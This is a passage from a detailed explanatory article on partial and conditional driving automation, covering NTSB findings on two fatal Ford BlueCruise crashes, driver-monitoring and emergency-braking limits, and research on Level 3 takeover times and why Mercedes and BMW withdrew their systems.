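The camera sits on top of the steering column. The software uses the position of the driver's head and eyes to work out which zone they are looking at, such as the windshield, the instruments, the centre screen or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windshield. After they have looked away continuously for 5 seconds, the car shows a message on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more insistent and include a vibration or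 similar signal, and eventually the car brakes to walking pace or a stop.

A 0.2-second look at the windshield resets the timer to zero. Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

### San Antonio: five seconds of glances

On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 at just under 75 mph, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

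The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station, and told police he had seen only "a black thing".

The NTSB lists where he looked in the last five seconds. The right-hand column applies Ford's rule to each glance.

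| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Duration | Ford's timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | Reaches 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Resets to zero |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | Resets to zero |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | Resets to zero |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every five seconds indefinitely without setting off a chime.

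Each glance at the screen was also shorter than 2 seconds, the longest that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices, so a system that applied this limit to single glances would not have flagged the driver either. The danger came from the pattern of his glances, especially how briefly he looked at the road.

Laboratory studies suggest that such looks are of little use for spotting something unexpected. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed to see about a quarter of a second of video to reach 80 percent accuracy, and older viewers needed nearly half a second. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) then put hazards in only 1 percent of clips, and viewers who saw only a brief clip missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. A car stopped on an open motorway at night is similarly rare, and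 it is harder to recognise than something swerving into the lane because a driver has to watch it grow larger for a moment to tell that it isn't moving.

The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and to overreliance on BlueCruise. Distraction is well supported, but overreliance is inferred from the driver's behaviour, his two earlier alerts and his familiarity with the car, which he had bought new and driven for almost 12,000 miles. He declined to speak to the NTSB, and he told Ford he was "definitely paying attention". People also look at navigation screens when they drive without automation, so the glances alone don't prove that BlueCruise caused them. But this crash resembles the laboratory experiments on complacency more closely than the Tempe crash does, because the driver had to navigate as part of the trip while the car seemed to be handling the driving.

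### Would a stricter rule have helped?

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. Its October 2025 protocol is newer than the two Fords, so the comparison shows what a different design could do, not what Ford had to do in 2022.

| | Ford's system in the two cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
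| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counts as distraction at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone in the hand | Not detected | Must detect it in certain positions |

None of the San Antonio driver's looks at the road would have reset the European count. The table of glances doesn't go back far enough to show whether the count would have reached 10 seconds, but Ford's servers had received a record of two alerts, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert means that the driver had been looking away for at least 5 seconds, or for 8 if he had been looking at the instruments. Adding the 4 seconds from the table, the NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which is well above the European threshold.

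The estimate is slightly too high for a strict 30-second window. The alert at 29 seconds followed 5 to 8 seconds of looking away, most of them before the window opened. The glances known to fall inside the window total about 10 to 13 seconds, just enough to reach the threshold.

The timing is less certain because the surviving data do not show whether the driver looked at the road for 2 seconds between the two alerts. If he did not, the European count would have reached 10 seconds by the time Ford's second alert sounded. If he did, the count would have restarted and reached 10 only in the last six seconds or so, or not at all.

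So the European rule might have produced a warning at about the same time as the one the driver actually got. Eight seconds before impact, he was about 270 metres from the Honda. A driver who took 2 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would have needed about 150 metres to stop. The alert came early enough for him to stop, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

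Another chime of the same kind probably wouldn't have changed this, though it might have prompted another quick glance at the road. Euro NCAP's 3-second limit on a single look could have helped more, because both earlier alerts would have come 2 to 5 seconds sooner, giving the driver more time to take in what was ahead.

Another weakness of Ford's design was that a driver's earlier inattention did not change how the system responded. Both alerts were the first chime in Ford's sequence, and the stronger measures follow only if a driver looks away continuously. A car could instead allow less time looking away after each alert, slow down, or turn off hands-free mode for the rest of the trip. The NTSB asked Ford to detect accumulated short glances and to time repeated alerts so that drivers spend less time looking away, but it did not specifically ask for these penalties.

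### Philadelphia: looking towards the road but not at it

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help its driver. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out.

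Several things went wrong at once, and the NTSB could not say how much each contributed.

The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but at a level that regular users can carry long after the effects have worn off. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial date set. A drunk driver is dangerous in any car, so we can learn little about BlueCruise in particular from this part of the crash, except that its camera was not built to detect drunkenness.

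**Speed.** The crash happened in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. At 71 mph, the bend and crest of the road gave the driver about 5 seconds to see the Elantra, compared with almost 8 at 45 mph. She may have had less than 5 seconds, because a car ahead of her could have hidden the obstruction before swerving around it at the last moment. Ford offers a cruise control that reads speed limit signs, but BlueCruise works without it, and the recorded speed shows that it was off. Even if it had been on, it would not necessarily have held the car to 45 mph, because drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

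Twenty-six seconds before impact, the driver got an alert for looking away. For the last five seconds, the software recorded with high confidence that her gaze was on the windshield. The camera also saved one picture, taken 2 seconds before the crash, in which she sits upright with her eyes open and her left hand holds a dark object with a straight edge and rounded corners, just inside the frame. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone company had no record of a call or message at that moment, and investigators never got access to the phone, so they could not check whether an app was open.

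Investigators then tested whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. They sat a man of similar height in another Mach-E, matched his position to the saved picture, and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the software classified his gaze as on the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at a mark just below the windshield, the software almost always classified his gaze correctly.

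The camera measures the direction of the eyes, not what they are focused on. It is mounted on the steering column, so it also can't see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windshield. A phone held there lies in almost the same direction as the road. The test shows that the error is possible and easy to repeat, but it used one person in a parked car, so it can't show how often the error occurs.

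The software registered no looking away in the last five seconds, so time limits of 3 seconds, 5 seconds or 10 seconds in 30 would all have given the same result. To catch her inattention, the car would have had to detect the phone or her lack of response to what was ahead.

Euro NCAP requires cars to detect a phone held against the steering wheel between 9 and 11 o'clock or between 1 and 3 o'clock. That might not have been enough either, since a car could pass and still miss a phone held at 12 o'clock. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has had its own ratings since 2024. It tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it notices a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether the driver can fool the hands-on-wheel check, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports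 both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but those competitors were weak.

### Why neither car braked

Both cars had automatic emergency braking, and neither driver had switched it off. It did not prevent the crashes, mainly because such systems have difficulty distinguishing a stopped vehicle from other stationary objects at high speed.

Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also detects signs, bridges and overpasses, which are stationary like a stopped car. To avoid braking for these, Ford programmed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for any object that the sensors have not detected moving. Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph, only emergency braking or the driver could keep the car from hitting a stopped vehicle.

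The emergency braking software combines camera and radar data, rates its confidence in a detected vehicle from 0 to 5, and brakes only at 5. In Philadelphia, it registered a stationary vehicle about 15 metres away, 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The camera alone registered no threat. The car requested a collision warning for the driver in the last 0.2 seconds, which was far too late to help. In San Antonio, the relevant module saved no data, but other recordings show that the car never requested emergency braking.

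Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect any current braking system based on radar and cameras to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds, and that its balance between missed hazards and false alarms was in line with the industry's. The same trade-off led Uber to hold back its brakes for a second. Ford's reasoning about braking is sound, but it leaves the driver as the main protection in this situation, and Ford did not make that clear. The owner's manual warns of limits at night, but it gives the system's working range as up to the car's top speed and does not state that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

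A buyer could not have learned this from safety ratings either. The Mach-E did well in tests of emergency braking with a stopped vehicle, but when Ford built these cars, the US tests went up to only 25 mph and the European ones to about 50. The NTSB thought the system would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit, so the driver's speed reduced both the car's ability to protect her and her own time to react.

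From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph, including in darkness. The NTSB calculated the possible effect on a crash like the one in San Antonio. A car that starts to brake hard 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle would stop in time from 62 mph, but from 74 mph it would still hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, that lower impact speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The standard sets no minimum speed reduction for cars travelling above 62 mph, so a manufacturer could comply with a much smaller reduction than in the NTSB's example.

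### Does Level 2 make driving safer?

There is good evidence that emergency braking prevents rear-end crashes. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited an IIHS finding that cars with collision warning and automatic braking have half as many of these crashes as cars without them. Adding automated steering has not shown a similar benefit. In the IIHS report *Convenience or Safety System?*, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, she found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 and concluded that it is a convenience.

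The study covers only two manufacturers and cars built between 2013 and 2019, before BlueCruise existed. It also compares cars that have a Level 2 system with cars that lack one, and owners may use the system for only part of their driving, which would make any effect, good or bad, look smaller. The result does not show that Level 2 causes crashes, but it does mean that manufacturers who present Level 2 as a safety feature have yet to produce evidence for that claim.

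US crash reports can't fill the gap. Under NHTSA's 2021 reporting order, manufacturers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla's cars may crash more often, but they also send crash data to the company automatically, and Ford's were not set up to do so. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The reports also don't include the miles driven with each system on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

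There is more evidence on what drivers do. In several field studies that the NTSB reviewed, people using Level 2 automation handled phones and screens more and looked away from the road for longer than when they drove themselves. Some of this may be sensible, because people tend to switch the automation on and relax where driving is easy. But Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more of this behaviour with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Endsley's automation conundrum predicts this.

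Drivers also adapt to the reminders. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied people whose cars required hands on the wheel. On average, they took their hands off long enough to get a first warning every 3.2 miles. Homendy said drivers learned the sequence of warnings and fitted other activities into the gaps. Drivers can therefore learn from a predictable timer how long they can look away. The San Antonio driver's glances seem to fit this pattern, although five seconds of data can't show whether he had learned the habit or was in a hurry to read the map.

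Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some failures. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), some drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on an obstacle but did not act because they expected the car to. For this reason, the NTSB wants manufacturers to design systems that keep drivers involved, as well as monitoring them. One method is for the driver and the car to steer together, so that the driver feels small corrections and keeps making them. NTSB investigators cite work suggesting that this keeps drivers more engaged but makes lane-keeping less precise. It also requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which hands-free mode was marketed as making unnecessary.

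Homendy drives a Level 2 car herself. She uses its adaptive cruise control but leaves the lane centring off, because she knows she would get distracted.

### What the NTSB asked for, and the replies

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked Ford to change the monitoring in its new cars so that it counts repeated short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and repeats its alerts at intervals that keep drivers' eyes on the road. It also asked Ford to make BlueCruise unavailable without emergency braking, which drivers can currently switch off, and to reduce how far BlueCruise can exceed the speed limit.

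The NTSB asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to have similar monitoring, record what the automation was doing before a crash, and notify the manufacturer when a crash happens. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for general guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, because the department's existing policy covers only higher levels.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. It promised to consider the recommendations seriously but did not commit to any. The statement about defects is accurate in a narrow sense, because the timer, camera and cruise control all seem to have worked as Ford designed them, but the NTSB was criticizing the design. The NTSB also credited Ford for restricting hands-free mode to suitable roads and for monitoring drivers' eyes, which some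 manufacturers had not done.

NHTSA has moved slowly. Its defects office opened its own investigation of BlueCruise, WardsAuto reports. The agency presented early results of research on driver monitoring in November 2025, but it has no standard for the technology. That same year, it dropped a plan to require cars to record data on automation. Congress had also told the Department of Transportation to require technology against drunk driving by November 2024, but NHTSA missed that deadline and expected to finish analysing public comments only in November 2026. The European Union, by contrast, has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

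### Tesla's supervised driving

The NTSB's concern about Level 2 began with four Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019. The drivers were using Autopilot, and the NTSB found overreliance in each case. Those cars checked attention only through the steering wheel, and drivers could easily satisfy that check. In the first crash, near Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and the car detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also Level 2. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 using it left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had the system on but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If those findings hold, the driver's input overruled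 the automation, as Tesla argued had happened in *Benavides*, and tracking his eyes would not by itself have prevented the crash.

NHTSA is investigating the Katy crash too. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams* (2026) reports that this is one of 46 special investigations the agency has opened over the past decade into Teslas with driver assistance or self-driving features. A separate inquiry covers 58 incidents in which cars using the technology reportedly broke traffic laws. The largest inquiry covers 3.2 million cars and examines how Full Self-Driving copes with fog, dust and sun glare. WTOP News' *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) notes that NHTSA raised it in 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp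 up investigation*, the agency is examining nine crashes in which the software failed to recognise poor visibility and alerted drivers only just before impact. Tesla says a software update would have affected about a third of them. NHTSA is not convinced that updates have solved the problem, and says drivers did not get enough time to take over.

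## Level 3 cars: how long a driver needs to take over

The driver of a Level 3 car may look away from the road, unlike the driver of a Ford in hands-free mode. The car therefore has to alert the driver early enough to take over, and handle the situation if the driver doesn't respond. Mercedes-Benz was the first maker to meet the international requirements for such a car, with Drive Pilot, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot. Both companies withdrew their systems in 2026, citing commercial and regulatory reasons rather than how long people need to take over, the question researchers have studied most.

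### Where drivers could look away

Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in May 2022. At first it worked only in jams and dense motorway traffic, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, and Mercedes later raised its top speed. While it was on, German drivers could legally watch television or a film, read a newspaper, or relax, according to Dnews' *Η Mercedes*. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW's customers could answer e-mail, provided they stayed ready to take over.

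| | Drive Pilot, Germany | Drive Pilot, United States | Personal Pilot, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | May 2022 | 2023 | March 2024 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 60 km/h |
| Roads | Motorways | Certain highways in California and Nevada | Motorways |

The American version also required daylight, clear weather and heavy traffic with a car ahead to follow, according to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*. A driver could therefore watch a film in a jam but had to drive again once the jam cleared, so takeovers were a routine part of using the system.

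### Ten seconds, then a stop

Mercedes gave drivers 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Under UN Regulation 157, the international standard for these systems, if the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

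Other clauses are meant to help the driver use the 10 seconds. The car has to check throughout the trip that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive, and it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. Screens built into the car must stop showing films or e-mail as soon as the request begins, according to UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation. This requirement does not cover newspapers or the driver's own phone.

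A driver who needs 25 seconds to take over doesn't necessarily crash when the 10 seconds run out, because by then the car is automatically braking or has stopped. But stopping is also risky. Both fatal Ford crashes began with a vehicle standing in a motorway lane. The risk is greater on an open motorway, where the drivers behind may be doing 130 km/h, than in a jam, where they are moving slowly and expect cars to stop.

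This matters more as the permitted speed rises. The original 2021 regulation covered speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, allowed lane changes and added provisions on the minimum risk manoeuvre. The amendment came into force in January 2023. A car that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder before it stops.

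A 10-second warning also doesn't help with sudden hazards. If another car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the Level 3 car has to brake by itself, and the regulation requires that it can. Takeover requests are for limits the car can detect in advance, such as the end of an approved stretch of road or traffic speeding up.

### What the driver has to do

Suppose a driver is reading e-mail in slow traffic when the car asks for help. The takeover goes roughly like this:

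1. The driver notices the request, which may be a sound, a light, a vibration or a combination.
2. The driver stops reading and puts the phone or tablet down.
3. The driver looks up and puts both hands on the wheel.
4. The driver works out what is happening: the car's speed and lane, the vehicles nearby, and why the car has asked.
5. The driver makes a first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The takeover time ends here.
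6. The driver steadies the car and completes whatever manoeuvre the situation requires.

The steps overlap in practice, and drivers often have their hands on the wheel (the third step) well before they understand the scene (the fourth). Moving the hands to the wheel is a practised action that is much the same on any road, but understanding the scene takes several looks, including some at the mirrors before a lane change, and the number depends on the traffic.

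Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cite two experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one scenario to another. This is probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input does change. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

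Researchers usually count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. These thresholds are practical, but a startled movement can meet them as well as a considered one, so the copilot of flight 447 would count as having taken over promptly.

Steadying the car can take longer than all the earlier steps of a takeover. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues tested 38 drivers in a simulator for *When Context Dominates* (2026) and measured the time from a driver's first input until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. This averaged about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and about 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. Some of the difference must come from the scenarios, because drivers have a reason to wait while a pedestrian is still moving. Talking or doing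 a memory exercise beforehand did not significantly change this time, but both tasks left the drivers' eyes free, unlike watching a film or reading a newspaper.

### How long takeovers take

The largest collection of takeover times is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies. Liang and colleagues summarise its results for 520 cases, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

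Individual drivers vary even more. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, report that drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) simulator study took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. The slowest driver might have been much quicker with a stopped lorry ahead. Still, many Level 3 takeovers aren't urgent either, and a driver who doesn't yet know why a takeover is needed can't tell how quickly to respond.

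Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a few take far longer, which gives the distribution of takeover times a long right tail. An average hides these slow responses. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and one takes 12, the average is 3 seconds, but a designer who allows 7 seconds still gives one driver in ten too little time. If a fleet of such cars issued a million takeover requests a year, drivers would respond too late to 100,000 of them. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution. Designers need to know how long the slowest 1 percent or 0.1 percent of drivers take, which an experiment with a few dozen people can't measure.

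Drivers also tend to respond faster when the situation is urgent and when the request reaches more than one sense. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), people on a phone call took 2.6 seconds with a visual request alone and 2.2 seconds when the car added a vibration. The evidence on age is mixed. Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds and younger ones 3.6, but Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups.

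Most of these figures come from simulators, and the few from real cars differ. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Manufacturers' records of this kind generally come from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so they don't show that simulators exaggerate the time a customer watching a film would need.

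Simulators could even underestimate how long drivers need, because participants know that the experiment is about taking over and have usually just practised it. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, whereas a commuter in a jam might use Drive Pilot for half an hour without one. That may be long enough for complacency to develop, since it took about twenty minutes to appear in the gauge experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues. But some participants may react more slowly than they would on a road because nobody gets hurt in a simulator. Without records of ordinary customers in Level 3 cars, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

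### From seconds to metres

At motorway speed, a car travels much farther during the same delay. The last column of the table adds the distance the car needs to stop, decelerating at 4 metres per second squared, if nobody responds within 10 seconds.

| Speed | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 25 seconds | 10 seconds, then an automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 167 m | 417 m | 201 m |
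| 95 km/h | 79 m | 264 m | 660 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 361 m | 903 m | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, a car needs more than half a kilometre's warning of a point where it can no longer drive itself if it is to give the driver the full 10 seconds and still be able to stop in time. A map can provide this warning for the end of a motorway, and other cars or a traffic service might report roadworks. But the car's camera will often not detect a broken-down vehicle at that distance, especially over a crest or behind a lorry. A Level 3 system that operates at higher speeds must therefore handle more hazards without the driver.

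Most experiments have tested fixed time budgets, commonly 7 seconds. In the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers had different goals. Wan and Wu (2018) looked for a safe and efficient takeover and found 10 seconds acceptable, whereas the older people in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds over 15.

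Too short a time budget leads to hard braking, sharp steering and sometimes a crash. A longer budget helps, though drivers use part of the extra time before taking over. Gold and colleagues (2013) found a mean takeover time of 2.1 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.9 seconds with a 7-second budget, so about 1.2 of the two added seconds were left for the manoeuvre.

A time budget can also be too long. If the car asks the driver to take over well before any reason is visible, the driver may think it's a false alarm and go back to the film. The review proposes an upside-down U, in which takeovers get better as the budget grows, level off, and then slowly get worse. The reviewers based this hypothesis on many dissimilar studies, and they call for experiments to measure the curve. The evidence that takeovers improve at first is much stronger than the evidence that they later get worse, and much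 of the harm from overly long budgets is to comfort and efficiency.

Liang and colleagues would replace the fixed figure with a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input. To find out how long it should be, researchers tested 57 people in a simulator, on a motorway at 100 km/h. A collision blocked the lane ahead, and the car signalled the driver to take over 7 seconds before reaching it. Each participant did this nine times, with different traffic levels and memory tasks. Everyone avoided the obstacle. Buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were associated with the smoothest driving and the greatest satisfaction, and most people wanted more time than they had.

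The experimenters derived a rule from these preferences, which adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver expected to take 2.5 seconds therefore gets a budget of 8.85 seconds, in which the car travels 148 metres at 60 km/h or 320 metres at 130 km/h. A driver expected to take 6 seconds gets 11.3 seconds, in which the car travels 188 or 408 metres at those speeds. This second budget is longer than Mercedes's 10 seconds.

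The rule gives 9.35 seconds to someone with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds but only 8.40 to someone with 3.1 seconds, who presumably needs more time. The experimenters also fitted a straight line to the same preferences (6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time), which avoids this drop. Both are based on how much time people would have liked after a single lane change in a simulator. Because nobody crashed with the 7-second budget, these preferences are weak evidence of how much time prevents crashes.

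### What happens after the switch

Wang and Zhou studied the moments after a takeover on real roads. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, all at Level 2. The drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and in most cases they probably took over without a takeover request. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how long a Level 3 driver needs, but it does show what happens to the gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver takes control.

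Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the system switched off to 10 seconds after. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of the remaining takeovers, the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the safety margin as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. For example, a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 8 seconds.

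In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 events, the smallest margin in the five seconds after the switch was lower than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average margin was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. An estimated three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. They tended to step in when a gap was closing, and a gap keeps closing until the car has slowed enough. Wang and Zhou say they can't tell from the data what would have happened if the system had stayed on. The recordings also come from people who had fitted their cars with openpilot, an open-source driving system, or a logger based on it, and such enthusiasts may be more alert than the average owner. But even among drivers who had their foot on the brake when they took over, the danger often peaked afterwards. A time budget that ends at the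 driver's first input would leave out the part of the takeover when the margin is smallest.

### Four design answers

Staged warnings split the request in two, with a first warning to get ready and a second to take control. This gives drivers time to put things down and look around before they have to act. In an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers did best with about 7 seconds between the warnings. With 9 seconds, they gave more attention to what they had been doing before. Staging also requires the car to detect the hazard early.

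Adaptive budgets would give more time to drivers who are slower to take over. The car would have to predict the takeover time before issuing the request, using the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and where the driver is looking. Liang and colleagues consider traffic and hand and foot position well-validated predictors. They class gaze as a strong but emerging predictor, sensitive to lighting and to anything that blocks the camera, which fits what happened in the Fords. In their simulator data, the adaptive rule matched people's preferred budgets with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. That is a modest gain, and no participant drove with an adaptive budget. A long fixed budget followed by a safe stop may do nearly as well, with fewer ways to fail.

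A third approach, shared control, avoids the handover by having the driver and the car steer together, as NTSB investigators discussed for Level 2 cars. In traded control, the driver and the car take turns, as they do at Level 3. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present both sides of a debate that they had held in front of their students for ten years.

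David Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation, because drivers who keep their hands on the wheel feel what it is doing and notice when it goes wrong. His best evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while every driver with full automation left the road.

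Joost de Winter replies that the everyday gains from shared steering are tiny. In one simulator study, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, and they drove faster with it, at 113 km/h rather than 106. Drivers also dislike a wheel that pushes back when their steering conflicts with the car's over a lane change. His more basic objection is that full automation already keeps a lane better than people do, so there is little point in having it share the steering with a person.

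I don't think the curve experiment is enough to judge Level 3 by, but knowing who is responsible in each design helps to settle the dispute.

The failure in it came without warning, whereas a Level 3 car must alert the driver to take over before it reaches a limit. Abbink himself accepts that taking turns is the better design once manufacturers are willing to take responsibility for the car while it drives. Shared control suits Level 2, where the driver remains responsible. It would defeat the purpose of Level 3, because drivers who must keep their hands on the wheel can't do other things, such as read, but it might help in the first seconds after a takeover.

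The fourth answer, a car that can always stop itself safely, is the only one that still works if the driver has fallen asleep or fainted. It is also expensive, because a car that has lost its brakes or power supply can't stop unless it has backups. Mercedes told WardsAuto that turning its current Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. Staged warnings and more time to respond can make automatic stops rarer, but they can't replace them while some drivers take far longer than most to take over.

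### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class at the start of 2026, and later out of the revised EQS. Auto.cz reports that the company cited lukewarm demand and high production costs. Mercedes also mentioned American regulation, which requires approval state by state, in comments to WardsAuto. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American customers had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a system that worked only in slow traffic. Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, later conceded that Mercedes had been "too early", according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

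BMW dropped Personal Pilot from the 7 Series that spring. BMWBlog reports that the company's development chief, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make the system profitable. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, a spokesperson had already cited limited benefit to customers. Personal Pilot cost €6,000, while the Level 2 system BMW planned as a replacement was expected to cost about €1,450. The Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they watch the road.

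None of these explanations mentions drivers who took over late. The research firm TechInsights thinks they are incomplete, and writes in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved". This is an analyst's opinion, and the firm gives no evidence of failed takeovers. The commercial reasons are still connected to the handover. Low speeds and light demands on the driver made a 10-second handover workable, but also made the system useless for most of a journey. The backup brakes and steering that allow a safe stop add to the price. A maker could have had a good takeover record and still found that few people would pay for the system.

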